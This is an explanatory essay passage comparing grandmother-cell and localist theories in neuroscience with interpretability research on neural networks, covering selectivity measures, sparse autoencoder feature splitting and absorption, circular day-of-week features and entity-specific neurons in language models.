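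Page's simulation removes an argument against localist face cells, but it isn't evidence that they exist. He thinks that recordings could rule out localist units only if they covered most of the relevant cells and most of the things those cells might stand for, which is probably unrealistic. His favourite positive evidence comes from Sakai, Naya and Miyashita, who in 1994 trained monkeys to associate pairs of visual patterns. Some cells in the inferotemporal cortex responded most to the patterns of one learned pair, and their responses weakened as the experimenters altered the patterns. This is the kind of systematic variation that Plaut and McClelland wanted for Young and Yamane's cell. It shows that the responses were centred on learned patterns, but a cell could have several such centres, and nobody could test every other pattern.

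### False alarms and misses

To claim that a unit detects X is to claim that it responds only to X and that it responds to every X. Precision, the fraction of the unit's responses that occur for X, measures the first, and recall, the fraction of cases of X to which the unit responds, measures the second. A unit can do well on one and badly on the other. The Aniston cell had perfect precision in its test, but it missed the pictures of her with Brad Pitt. The Arabic latent in the one-layer language model was strongly active almost only on Arabic text, but it missed the prefix "al-".

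The answer also depends on what counts as a response. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* describes a hippocampal neuron that fired 45% of its spikes in a session in response to a picture of Stonehenge. The rest occurred during 11 other pictures or between trials. A burst from this neuron was a good sign that the Stonehenge picture was being shown, but a single spike was more likely to have occurred at some other time.

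In artificial networks, researchers can measure both quantities over a very large set of images. Gale, Martin and colleagues, including Bowers, did this in 2020 in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs trained to identify objects or scenes?* They compared several measures of selectivity on units in AlexNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and found that two popular measures made units look much more selective than they were.

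One of these compares a unit's average activation for its best class, m₁, with its average for all the other classes, m₂:

selectivity = (m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 for a tenth of goldfish photographs and a hundredth of all other photographs, and is otherwise silent. Then m₁ is 1 and m₂ is 0.1, so the unit scores 0.82 out of 1. But it doesn't respond to 90% of goldfish photographs. And if the 1,000 classes are equally common, about 99% of the photographs that activate it show something else, because other photographs outnumber goldfish photographs 999 to 1.

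The other measure is the proportion of the images that activate a unit most strongly that belong to one class. Gale and colleagues call this "precision", but it is precision at a very high threshold. A unit could score perfectly because the 100 images that activate it most strongly all show goldfish, even if it doesn't respond to most other goldfish and responds only a little less strongly to thousands of cars.

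When Gale and colleagues counted hits and false alarms, the most selective units had low hit rates, high false-alarm rates or both. None was nearly as selective as the letter units that Bowers and colleagues had found in recurrent networks. Units that earlier researchers had called "object detectors" in two other image networks did no better. This is strong evidence against localist units for objects in the hidden layers of these networks, and it comes from researchers who had not hoped to find it. Some of the false alarms may be due to the labels, since a photograph labelled "desk" may also show a bookshelf. Wrong labels are less likely to explain the low hit rates.

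### Scores that depend on the list

A selectivity score covers only the concepts that researchers thought to test. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) states this limit explicitly. Knauer and Rodner studied TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data, while it processed records from a hospital emergency department. The concepts they tested were diagnostic codes, such as the one for transport accidents.

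For each neuron and concept, they found the fraction of neurons whose activity was at least as informative about the concept as that neuron's. The negative logarithm of this fraction is the surprisal, which is large when few other neurons are as informative. A neuron's selectivity for a concept is its surprisal for that concept divided by the sum of its surprisals for all the concepts on the list.

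A neuron with a surprisal of 6 for transport accidents and 1 for each of ten other diagnoses has a selectivity of 6/16, or 0.38. Dropping five of the other diagnoses raises it to 6/11, or 0.55, though the neuron hasn't changed. Knauer and Rodner note that shorter lists of diagnoses tend to give higher scores. The highest score they found was 0.73, for a neuron associated with congenital conditions, and their best examples were statistically significant on only two of four prediction tasks. They concluded that some neurons were moderately selective and that none was a grandmother cell.

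The choice of inputs can be as important as the choice of concepts. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an earlier language model from Google, by collecting the sentences that most strongly activated each neuron they examined from several sets of text. The sentences from one set often had an obvious common theme, but the same neuron often seemed to stand for something else when they used another set. The same happened with directions that combined many neurons.

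Part of the explanation is that each set of text covers only a narrow range of English sentences. If a neuron responds to several kinds of sentence but a set of text contains only one of them, the neuron will look monosemantic there. Human recordings carry the same risk. If researchers show a patient mostly film stars and landmarks, a cell may look dedicated to one actress because they never tested it with her co-stars or with a tool from the patient's workshop.

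Researchers can test a language model on a far wider range of text than the range of pictures they can show a patient. Bricken and colleagues also sampled examples from the whole range of a feature's activation, but this does not guard against a narrow dataset, because the examples all come from that dataset.

### Interpretable latents in a random transformer

Even a unit with perfect precision and recall may reveal little about what a network has learned. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers that had random weights and had never learned from any text. They used an automated test in which one language model explains a latent and another uses the explanation to predict when the latent is active. Latents from the random and the trained transformers often got similar scores.

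Even in a random transformer, the residual stream starts with a separate vector for each token, so an SAE can learn a latent that responds to every "nature" and nothing else. The latent is easy to interpret, and its response shows that the word is present. But its selectivity comes from the input, not from the transformer's training.

Bricken and colleagues had already made a similar comparison in 2023, and their results partly answer this one. In a copy of their one-layer model with random weights, they found many latents for single tokens but could make little sense of the others. In the trained model, they could interpret latents that depended on context. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the tokens alone can explain. The two results are compatible, because an automated score can rate a latent for one word as highly as one for an abstract idea.

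Heap and colleagues recommend routinely testing random models for comparison and measuring how abstract the latents are. The Golden Gate Bridge latent should do well on such a test, because nothing in a random network would make the activations for a word and its translation similar.

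## What counts as one thing

Every test of selectivity starts from a list of things, and changing the list can change whether a cell counts as responding to one thing or several. Localists give each familiar person, object or word its own unit, but this leaves open what counts as a separate thing. Plaut and McClelland think this may be the hardest problem for the localist theory. Interpretability researchers have met the same problem with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which divide up a model's activity differently depending on dictionary size.

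### Tulips and toast

Plaut and McClelland consider four examples: McClelland's maternal grandmother, Plaut's 2001 Volkswagen Jetta, a tulip in a vase on McClelland's dining room table, and the piece of toast they imagine Bowers ate on the morning of 28 February 2009. The grandmother is the easiest case, because she is one person and her grandson knew her well. Bowers encountered the toast only once. He recognised it as toast from his experience with other pieces, so a unit dedicated to that piece could not have helped him.

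People recognise many things, such as toast, passing cars and dogs in the park, as members of a class rather than as individuals. A localist theory therefore needs units for classes as well as for individuals. The reading model already has units for classes, since its unit for "time" responds to every occurrence of the word.

Once units stand for classes, a localist has to decide how finely to divide the classes. Toast varies in its bread, slicing, toasting and spread. A single toast unit treats buttered toast and Marmite toast identically, although the difference matters to someone eating it. Separate units for each spread would still ignore how burnt the toast is. In some models, a vigilance parameter determines how finely classes are divided by setting how closely a new input must match an existing category to join it. Plaut and McClelland answer that wherever the localist stops dividing,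 by hand or with such a parameter, some unit will respond identically to inputs that differ in a way that matters in some context.

The localist could instead give every instance its own unit. A new slice of toast would activate the units for many earlier slices, and their combined activity would identify it. But the knowledge of what toast is would lie in the connections of all those units, and Plaut and McClelland say this is surely not a localist representation.

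Their argument shows that no single unit can represent every distinction that matters. It doesn't rule out a unit for toast, because other units could represent the other distinctions.

### What a person can identify

Bowers replied in 2010 that the theory needs one unit for each "equivalent class of familiar things". McClelland needs a unit for a particular tulip only if he can tell it from other tulips. Otherwise he may have a general tulip unit at the top of his visual hierarchy, and he identifies the flower as a tulip when that unit passes its threshold. He still sees the particular tulip vividly because a specific set of neurons is active across all levels of the hierarchy.

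This answers the objection that distinctions get lost, but it leaves the details of the individual tulip to a pattern over many neurons. Bowers can accept that, since localists allow distributed codes at other levels. Under Bowers's rule, what counts as one thing also depends on what the patient can identify, which an experimenter can find out by asking. The multi-unit that responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple came from a patient who thought they were the same building, so it counts as responding to one thing, even though an architect would count two.

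The rule is less helpful for deciding how finely to divide categories. Someone who can identify a tulip can usually also identify a red tulip and a wilted red tulip. If tulips came in ten colours, five shapes and four states of freshness, 19 units could represent all the properties, but a person could identify 200 combinations of them. Bowers needs another rule to determine which combinations get their own units. He could limit units to familiar combinations, but familiarity is a matter of degree, so he would still have to choose a cutoff.

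### An individual or a category

The psychologist Max Coltheart raised a different objection in a comment on Bowers's post. Bowers had called one's grandmother a familiar category, but Coltheart objected that a category is a class of things and a grandmother is a single thing. He had argued in an earlier paper that a cell for a category, however narrow, is by definition not a grandmother cell. Bowers answered that neurons can be highly selective at different levels of description. For example, the hand cells Gross found may respond to a basic category, and the Jennifer Aniston cell to something more specific.

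Coltheart is right about what "grandmother cell" means, and Lettvin's story supports him, because Portnoy loses the idea of his own mother but keeps the idea of a mother. On this definition a tulip cell is not a grandmother cell, and the argument about toast doesn't count against grandmother cells. But the definition also greatly narrows the theory, because it would exclude cells for kinds of objects, and perhaps cells for words, if each printed "time" counts as a separate thing.

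Even a neuron that responds to only one person responds to a class of experiences, which might include her face from the left, her face from the right and a photograph of her as a girl. Plaut and McClelland ask which experiences with entities should count as "the same thing".

"One thing" is still clearest for individuals, because whether two photographs show the same woman is a fact about the world. If a cell fires for her double, that response is an error. By this standard the response to the Baha'i Temple was also an error, although it was correct by Bowers's rule. There is no similar fact about whether a tulip cell should respond to a tulip with ruffled petals that looks like a peony. Most of the latents in a language model's dictionary stand for classes, so "one thing" is less clear for them.

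### Feature splitting

The size of an SAE's dictionary, which researchers choose before training, works much like the vigilance parameter. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A larger dictionary had three latents in its place, one responding to letters in base64 text, another to digits, and the third to stretches that encode ordinary characters. Researchers call this feature splitting. The larger dictionary separates letters from digits, but an observer has to check three latents to find out whether a text is in base64.

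Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a similar split in an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 model. One latent responded to tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another to tokens starting with a capital "L". To detect such splits automatically, the team trained probes on one latent, then two, and so on. They counted a split whenever an extra latent raised the probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03. They do not think splitting is necessarily a problem, because both latents are easy to recognise and either division might be useful.

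### The latent that missed "short"

Chanin and colleagues are more worried by what they call feature absorption, in which a latent for a general property fails to activate in some cases because a more specific latent activates instead. They showed Gemma 2 examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and then asked for the first letter of another word. One latent seemed to stand for "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. But it did not activate on "short", even though the model could spell the word. A latent for the word "short" activated instead.

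They compared both latents with a linear probe trained to detect an initial S. The "short" latent's direction overlapped only about a fifth as much with the probe's as the S latent's did. But the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it added roughly the same amount of the S direction to the residual stream.

Switching off the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the answer S far more than switching off any other latent. When Chanin and colleagues first removed the S component from the latent's direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. The model therefore relied on the same S direction for "short" as the probe had found for other words, although the latent that seemed to represent this property was inactive. The dictionary had used separate latents for a property that the model represented with a single direction.

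The penalty on activations explains why. Suppose "starts with S" has direction a and everything else particular to "short" has direction b, where a and b are perpendicular unit vectors. The activation for "short" is then a + b. Two latents with directions a and b can reproduce it with activations of 1 each, at a penalty of 2λ. A single latent along a + b needs an activation of √2, at a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both solutions are exact, but the second has the lower penalty, so training favours a "short" latent that includes the S direction and an S latent that stays off for "short".

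Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside a more common one, the latent for the common feature stopped responding whenever the rarer feature was present.

They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. It was more frequent in wider and sparser SAEs, so using a larger dictionary does not fix the problem. The true rate is probably higher than they measured, because they counted only cases in which the main latents did not activate at all and one other latent had by far the largest effect. The Arabic latent's failure to activate on the prefix "al-" may also be a case of absorption. To confirm this, someone would have to show that the latent for the prefix includes part of the direction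 for Arabic script.

### In search of canonical units

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any dictionary size gives the right list of features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of atomic units, which cannot be divided into smaller ones.

Leask and colleagues tested completeness by "stitching" dictionaries together. They took two SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, one with 768 latents and one with 1,536, and added latents from the larger to the smaller. Adding a latent usually made the reconstruction more accurate if its direction was unlike any in the smaller SAE (a cosine similarity below 0.7). Adding a more similar latent usually made the reconstruction less accurate, because the combined dictionary then represented the same information twice. They could correct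 this by removing the matching latents from the smaller SAE.

The larger SAE had 657 latents without a close match in the smaller one. One of them responded to "make sure", and the nearest directions in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. The smaller SAE was therefore incomplete. Each further increase in size examined, up to 12,288 latents, also produced new latents.

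Some latents in the larger SAE seem to combine features, since each resembled several latents in the smaller one. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe any coloured shape with two active at a time, while nine latents, one for each combination, need only one active. As with "short", this reduces the penalty from 2λ to 1.41λ, so the penalty favours a latent for blue squares even if the model represents blue and square separately.

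Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" described each of the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 dictionary with an average of about four of its 2,304 latents. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. One for rugby included parts for sport, Ireland and words starting with R. Given a description of the parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

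These results show that many latents have interpretable parts, but they are weaker evidence that a latent consists only of those parts. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation among the directions, and most of the Einstein latent's parts would also fit the Swiss mathematician Leonhard Euler. The rest of the direction may contain something particular to Einstein. In that case the latent would resemble one of Plaut and McClelland's overlapping patterns, with some components representing what he shares with other people and some representing what sets him apart.

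Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of atomic features, and they advise researchers to choose the size that suits the task. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist. The sparsity penalty would produce latents for blue squares even in a model with a definite list of six features, so finding such latents doesn't show whether canonical units exist.

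### Seven days on a circle

For days of the week, the arrangement may matter as much as the days themselves. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, grouped SAE latents with similar directions and looked at the activations each group reproduced. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, one group arranged the seven days in order around a circle, and another did the same for the months.

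Engels and colleagues asked when a two-dimensional feature like this is really two simpler ones. They call a feature reducible if, after a suitable rotation and shift, it splits into parts that are statistically independent or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be independent parts, while breeds of dog might be parts that never occur together. A feature that can't be split either way is irreducible and counts as one feature, however many dimensions it has.

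Real activations seldom meet these conditions exactly, so reducibility is measured by degree. The circles for days of the week, months of the year and years of the twentieth century all ranked among the 30 least reducible of 1,000 groups in GPT-2. Under the strict definition, though, it matters whether the days are separate points or parts of a continuous ring. If each day were an exact point, a straight line could pass through any two of the seven. Those two days would form a simpler part that never occurs together with the other five, so the feature would be reducible. A continuous ring can't be split in this way.

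Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circle. Mistral 7B correctly answers 31 of 49 questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" When they moved the point for the day to another day's position on the circle, and replaced the rest of the activation with an average, the model's answer changed accordingly. In early layers this worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also has the circle but gets only 8 of the 49 questions right, so having the circle does not guarantee that a model can use it.

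Engels and colleagues found one sign that the ring is continuous. Phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Sunday, and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but doubt that they represent time. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, although neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" had effects of similar size. They then gave the model the prompt "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway towards the next day on the ring changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, while moving it equally far in a direction outside the ring changed the prediction by one to two hours.

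Gupta and colleagues also tested sentences that leave the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves". The activation stayed near one day's direction and moved towards the centre of the circle, rather than falling between the two days. When they pushed the activation around the ring in an early layer, the model's output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between. Activations from about 33,000 excerpts of ordinary web text also formed seven clusters, once the researchers subtracted the effect of the preceding words.

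The evidence therefore favours seven states in a shared plane, rather like a dial with seven settings. An engineer could count the dial as one part or as seven positions and understand how it works either way. A list of seven latents would describe the states correctly but omit their order, unless it also recorded the angles between the latents' directions. The order may matter less than it seems to, since Gupta and colleagues cite a study in which a model represents a cyclic concept as a circle but doesn't use the circle for the calculation. Days are also unusually discrete, and colours might give a different result.

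### The strong feature hypothesis

Some researchers have hoped that a large enough dictionary would list everything a model represents. This assumes that each thing has its own direction and that each direction has one meaning a person can understand. Critics call this assumption the strong feature hypothesis. A weaker version is only that many things have their own directions, and the latents for Arabic script and the Golden Gate Bridge are good evidence for that.

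One argument against the strong version is that the idea of a simple concept doesn't determine how finely to divide concepts. "Dog" could be one concept or a collection of breeds. A dictionary can always be enlarged to make finer distinctions, and in the extreme case it would have a latent for every passage in the training data. Such a dictionary would be very sparse but would explain nothing.

Another argument is that some parts of a calculation have no meaning outside it. For example, a model that repeats an internal step may keep count of the repetitions. Texts that produce a count of three might have nothing else in common, so a researcher who read them would conclude that the direction that represents this count was polysemantic, although it has one precise role.

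A system can also act on knowledge that no part of it represents. A route planner that compares every possible route might always avoid a certain bridge because the roads on either side are slow. Its memory would contain only roads and travel times, with no rule about avoiding the bridge. If language models work like this in places, a complete list of their features would still leave out some of the knowledge they act on.

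These arguments are a problem for the plan to understand a model by cataloguing all its features. They are less of a problem for a researcher looking for one particular feature, who only needs that feature to have a direction. Marks's experiment, which removed gender-related latents from a classifier, did not depend on a complete list of features.

### Nested dictionaries and stable atoms

Other researchers have tried to improve the dictionary. In a nested dictionary, or Matryoshka SAE (named after the Russian dolls), a small set of latents has to reconstruct the activation by itself. Each successively larger set, which includes the previous one, has to do the same.

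This removes much of the reason for absorption. Suppose the small set includes the S latent but not the "short" latent. If the S latent is active for "short", the small set reproduces a and misses b, with a squared error of 1. If the S latent is silent, the small set misses both, and the error is 2. Absorption still reduces the penalty by about 0.59λ but now adds 1 to the error, so it would lower the total loss only if λ were above about 1.7. In an ordinary SAE, absorption reduces the penalty by the same amount without adding any error.

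A nested dictionary can have one latent for "starts with S" and another for the word "short", with both active on that word. It suits classes within classes, such as tulips within flowers. But researchers still choose the size of each nested set, so the method provides several levels of detail without evidence that any of them is natural.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, propose a mathematical criterion in place of a list of concepts. They define "atoms" as directions that can reproduce a model's activations in sparse combinations and remain distinguishable from one another. If at most K atoms are active at once, the overlap between any two has to be less than

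1 / (2K − 1)

The limit is 1/5 for three active atoms and about 0.01 for 50. The earlier example of 50 features in 25 dimensions, with overlaps of 1/7, meets the condition for three active features and just fails it for four.

Hu and colleagues score a dictionary on fidelity, which is how accurately it reproduces the activations, and on what they call stability, which is how closely it meets this condition. They compared five types of SAE on eight combinations of model and dataset. A type whose latents switch on only above a positive threshold or below a negative one had the best average on both scores in all eight. More stable dictionaries tended to have more monosemantic entries, with a rank correlation of 0.71 over 40 comparisons.

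Stability in this sense guarantees that each activation has only one description in a given dictionary, but other dictionaries may also pass the test, and another training run may not find the same atoms. For the coloured shapes, the dictionary of six latents for colours and shapes and the dictionary of nine latents for combinations both reproduce every shape exactly and pass, at least with the ordinary measure of overlap (Hu and colleagues use a modified one). The six latents can all be at right angles, so their overlap of zero is below the limit of 1/3 for two active latents. The nine latents overlap by up to 1/2, but only one is active at a time, so their limit is 1.

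The atoms also don't match a human list of basic meanings. Hu and colleagues compared them with HowNet, a database in which experts describe concepts using a fixed set of basic meanings. Only about 1% of these meanings corresponded to a single atom, and most needed a combination of more than six atoms from different layers. If the atoms are the right units for the model, then it uses a distributed code for most of HowNet's basic meanings. This fits the weak feature hypothesis but counts against the idea that each direction stands for one concept a person would recognise.

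### One cell, two actors

These definitions can give different counts for the hippocampal neuron that responded to both Jennifer Aniston and Lisa Kudrow. By Coltheart's definition, it responds to two things, because they are two people. Bowers's rule allows a count of one or two. The patient could presumably identify each actress, which makes two things, but someone who knows *Friends* can also identify "actresses from *Friends*" as a class, and a cell for that class would respond to one thing.

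A cell for the class should respond to the other actresses as well, but this one did not respond to other members of the cast. A localist could narrow the class to blonde women in *Friends*, but that class, like "words that start with S, except *short*", is drawn to fit the responses. Unless the narrower class predicts responses to new pictures, it is more reasonable to say that the cell responds to two people whom the patient associates.

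The neuron that responded to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren is harder to judge, because it may represent Rocky's opponents as a class. Showing the patient pictures of Carl Weathers, who played another opponent, would be a good test, provided the patient knew him and his role. A response would support a single class, while no response would favour an association between Mr. T and Lundgren.

Suppose that a latent in a language model responds equally to the names Aniston and Kudrow. A larger dictionary might split it into one latent for each actress, and a meta-SAE might then find a part that the two latents share, so counting latents would not show whether the original stood for one thing or two. A researcher could instead switch the original latent off and see what the model gets wrong. The latent carries one thing if the model loses only what the two women have in common, such as their connection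 with *Friends*, but it carries information about two people if the model also confuses their other films or their characters' names.

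## Whether the single neuron is a working unit

A neuron can respond to one thing without the rest of the system using the response. If the neuron is a working unit, changing it alone should change what the brain or network does. Describing the system neuron by neuron should also capture something that is lost when the axes are rotated so that each one combines several neurons. Researchers can run both tests directly on artificial networks, but in brains they have mostly relied on indirect evidence.

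### Selective cells that may do nothing

Thomas and French (2016), in *Grandmother cells*, accept that very selective neurons exist but doubt that they contribute to recognition. They imagine a machine that measures a customer's weight, cholesterol and blood sugar, then serves pie, salad, noodles or steak. One extra unit in its network learns to switch on a light whose colour matches the dish. The light perfectly predicts the dish, but the machine would serve the same food without it.

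Thomas and French describe three ways of wiring grandmother cells into a brain. In the "dead-end" version, the cells receive signals from a distributed population but have no effect on what the person says or does. In the "bottleneck" version, nearly all the signals that lead the person to say "Hi, Grandma" pass through the cells. In the "integrated" version, both the population and the grandmother cells drive the response, but the population is enough by itself. Thomas and French think the integrated version is the most likely.

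Their main evidence comes from 219 neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, recorded while monkeys sorted pictures into trees and non-trees. A Kohonen network, a program that learns to group similar patterns, used the recordings to classify the pictures correctly 83% of the time. Leaving out the 57 neurons that responded to only one category did not significantly change its accuracy, but leaving out 49 neurons that responded to both categories, and more strongly to one, made it much less accurate.

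The researchers excluded these neurons from the analysis but did not disable them in the monkey. The result shows that the other neurons carried enough information to sort the pictures, but not which neurons the monkey used. None of the 57 selective neurons responded to every picture in its preferred category, so none would count as a tree unit by Page's definition. A cell for one particular oak would hardly help to separate 200 trees from 200 other things, though it might be essential for recognising that oak.

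Even removing real cells could give a misleading result. Suppose an output neuron fires when its input exceeds 10, and the distributed population and the grandmother cells each supply 12. Removing either group makes no difference, because the other is enough to make the neuron fire. Removal tests whether cells are necessary, so an experimenter who wants to know whether they are sufficient has to activate them while the other group is silent.

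### Patients who lose one face

Thomas and French also argue that if grandmother cells mattered, some patients should lose the ability to recognise one person and no one else. They know of no such case. They cite a review of 79 patients who had lost knowledge of particular kinds of things, most often whole biological categories. Some had more trouble with fruit and vegetables than with animals, or the reverse, but none had lost just one familiar thing. People with prosopagnosia have trouble recognising faces in general.

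Localists reply that many redundant cells represent each familiar person. If 1,000 cells scattered through a region represent grandmother and an injury destroys half the region's cells at random, the chance of losing all 1,000 is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Such an injury would weaken the response to every familiar person without eliminating the response to any one of them.

Thomas and French answer that neurons with similar preferences tend to lie together in columns, so the copies should be close together. Early Alzheimer's disease, which begins with small areas of damage, should then sometimes destroy the cells that stand for one person. But the other cells in the column would probably stand for similar people, so the damage would have to be very precise to spare them. Lettvin's fictional surgeon could remove the mother cells alone because he knew which they were. A patient who could no longer recognise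 one acquaintance might also never see a neurologist.

The absence of such patients is therefore good evidence against a code that depends on a few cells in one place, but weak evidence against one with many scattered copies. But if localists posit enough copies, no natural injury could refute the theory, and an experimenter would have to find and silence every copy of one cell type to test it. This kind of experiment is much easier in artificial networks.

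### Removing units from image classifiers

In 2018, Ari Morcos and colleagues removed units from trained image classifiers and found that a unit's selectivity for one class poorly predicted how much overall accuracy the network lost without it. Bolei Zhou and colleagues confirmed this the same year and also measured accuracy for each class. Removing a single unit hardly changed overall accuracy but could significantly reduce accuracy on particular classes, and selectivity helped predict which units mattered to individual classes.

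Removing a single unit can stop a network from recognising one class while barely changing its overall accuracy. Suppose a network sorts pictures into 1,000 equally common classes, and removing one unit makes it fail on every picture of one class. Its overall accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. An experiment on grandmother cells therefore has to measure recognition of the grandmother separately, because the loss would barely register in an average over everything the network recognises.

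### Two hundred entities in a language model

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for such item-specific effects in language models. They searched for "entity cells", MLP neurons that respond to one particular person, place, film or organisation, and then changed those neurons' activations. They used 200 popular entities and seven models, and got their clearest results with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B.

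The search used short prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". For each prompt, the researchers recorded every MLP neuron's activation at the last token of the name. They subtracted the neuron's average over 399 general prompts and divided by its standard deviation there, which gives a rescaled activation z. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, a neuron's stability score for an entity is

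S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

A neuron whose z averages 20 scores 100 if the standard deviation is 4, but only 40 if it is 10. The neuron with the highest score for each entity became its candidate cell. For 99% of the entities, the candidate was in the first six of the model's 28 layers.

The score is high when a neuron responds strongly and steadily to an entity, but it doesn't measure whether the neuron is quiet for other entities. A neuron that responded to every American president could rank first for Obama. Yona and colleagues also list as a limitation that they used only two prompts per entity, so a neuron can look steady by chance. A neuron with z values of 5.0 and 5.1 scores about 510, while one with values of 20 and 24 scores 242.

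Some of the neurons respond to more than one form of a name. One was the top candidate for most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama", another for both "FBI" and its full name, and another for "Paris" in several scripts. This invariance resembles that of the Halle Berry cell. But one neuron was the top candidate for both Japan and the Empire of Japan, another for Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and a third for Troy and Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end with the same word, and the researchers recorded at the last token, so these three neurons may represent a word or a place rather than one entity.

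### Suppressing and activating one cell

Yona and colleagues tested whether the model depends on a cell by multiplying the cell's activation by factors from 1 down to −3. At −3, the score for recall of facts about Obama dropped from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Trump, the control, fell only to 0.996. For 131 of the 200 cells, this kind of suppression substantially reduced recall of the cell's own entity without disrupting the model in general.

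Multiplying the neuron's activation by −3 reverses and triples its usual contribution to the residual stream, a change four times as large as removing the neuron. The model may fail because this reversed output disrupts later layers. The result shows that the neuron can block recall of Obama, but it is weaker evidence that recall depends on the neuron's normal output.

The researchers then tested whether activating a cell was enough to restore the facts. They replaced the name in a question with the letter X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the model's internal state at X to an average over many entities. They then changed the activation of the chosen cell. They counted an answer as correct if its first token was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

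The 131 cells that had passed the suppression test gave 262 questions. With the name present, the model answered 109 of them correctly by this criterion, and the researchers reported the effect of activation on those 109:

| What the researchers put at X | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| The average entity alone | 1.8% |
| The average entity and another entity's cell | 1.8% |
| The average entity and the right cell | 63.3% |

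The 109 questions covered 79 entities. Activating one neuron was enough for 41 of these, and activating the five highest-scoring neurons raised the number only to 42.

Yona and colleagues tried nine activation strengths for each entity, from the cell's usual difference from the average to 200 times that difference, and kept the best. This makes the result look better than a fixed strength would, but it probably does not explain the whole effect. If each of nine attempts had an independent 1.8% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 15% of the time, far less than 63.3%. Still, activating a cell at 200 times its usual strength provides little evidence of what it does in ordinary text, a problem that also affects experiments that clamp SAE latents.

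The effects are much less reliable in other models. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B had the same top cell for 190 of the 200 entities, but the evidence was already weaker in the newer Qwen3-8B. The next table includes four models from other families. It uses a different criterion for success, based on how much of the correct answer's usual probability returns, and allows up to five neurons per entity:

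| Model | Cells that passed the suppression test | Entities then recovered by activation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In OLMo, suppressing a cell also affected the control entity, so the loss was less specific. The Qwen result may depend on that model's training text or on some other peculiarity of its training. All 200 entities are popular, so the result also doesn't show whether a model has such cells for people rarely mentioned in its training text.

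### A code for Obama or a way to reach it

The Obama cell may act like a light switch, which is necessary and sufficient for the light to come on in a house with working electricity but does not contain the electricity. The cell always adds the same vector, multiplied by its activation, whether the question is about Obama's wife or his birthplace. Later parts of the model must turn that vector into "Michelle" or "Hawaii". Yona and colleagues conclude much the same, that the cells "gate access to distributed factual circuits".

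In Plaut and McClelland's terms, most of the model's knowledge of Obama is then outside the cell's connections. The connections may contain the link between his name and a pattern that the later layers can use. This is close to Arruda and Quian Quiroga's account of concept cells as pointers to details stored elsewhere.

A localist could accept this and still call the cell a localist unit, since the reading model's unit for "time" does not store knowledge about time either. Bowers requires only that a unit identify one familiar thing, and a cell that turns many spellings of Obama's name into one signal seems to do so. On this view, the model has a local code for recognising Obama and a distributed code for what it knows about him.

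Suppressing the Obama cell should also affect recall of Obama and of no other entity, but comparisons with a few controls cannot establish this. A full test would suppress each of the 200 cells in turn and measure recall of all 200 entities each time, a total of 40,000 combinations. Suppressing the cell shared by Madrid and its football club would presumably affect recall of both.

Page also requires a unit for every familiar item. In Qwen2.5-7B, only 74 of the 200 entities had a single neuron that passed both the suppression test and the probability-based activation test. Some of the others may have several redundant neurons, so that suppressing one has little effect. Testing this would require suppressing groups of neurons. As the results stand, Qwen2.5-7B has local access to some entities but is not localist for entities in general.

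### What rotation changes

These experiments change one neuron at a time, but researchers can also change the activation along any other direction in activation space. Whether single neurons are a more meaningful unit than other directions depends partly on how the next stage uses their activations.

Suppose a layer produces the activations h, and the next stage only multiplies them by a table of weights V. We can rotate the activations by a matrix R and apply the opposite rotation, Rᵀ, to the weights. The result is the same:

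(VRᵀ)(Rh) = Vh

This calculation doesn't favour the original axes, but a function that acts on each neuron separately, such as the ReLU, does. Suppose two neurons have totals of 1 and −1 before the ReLU. The ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the totals 45 degrees clockwise, they become (0, −1.41), and the ReLU turns both into zero, so rotating back gives (0, 0) instead of (1, 0).

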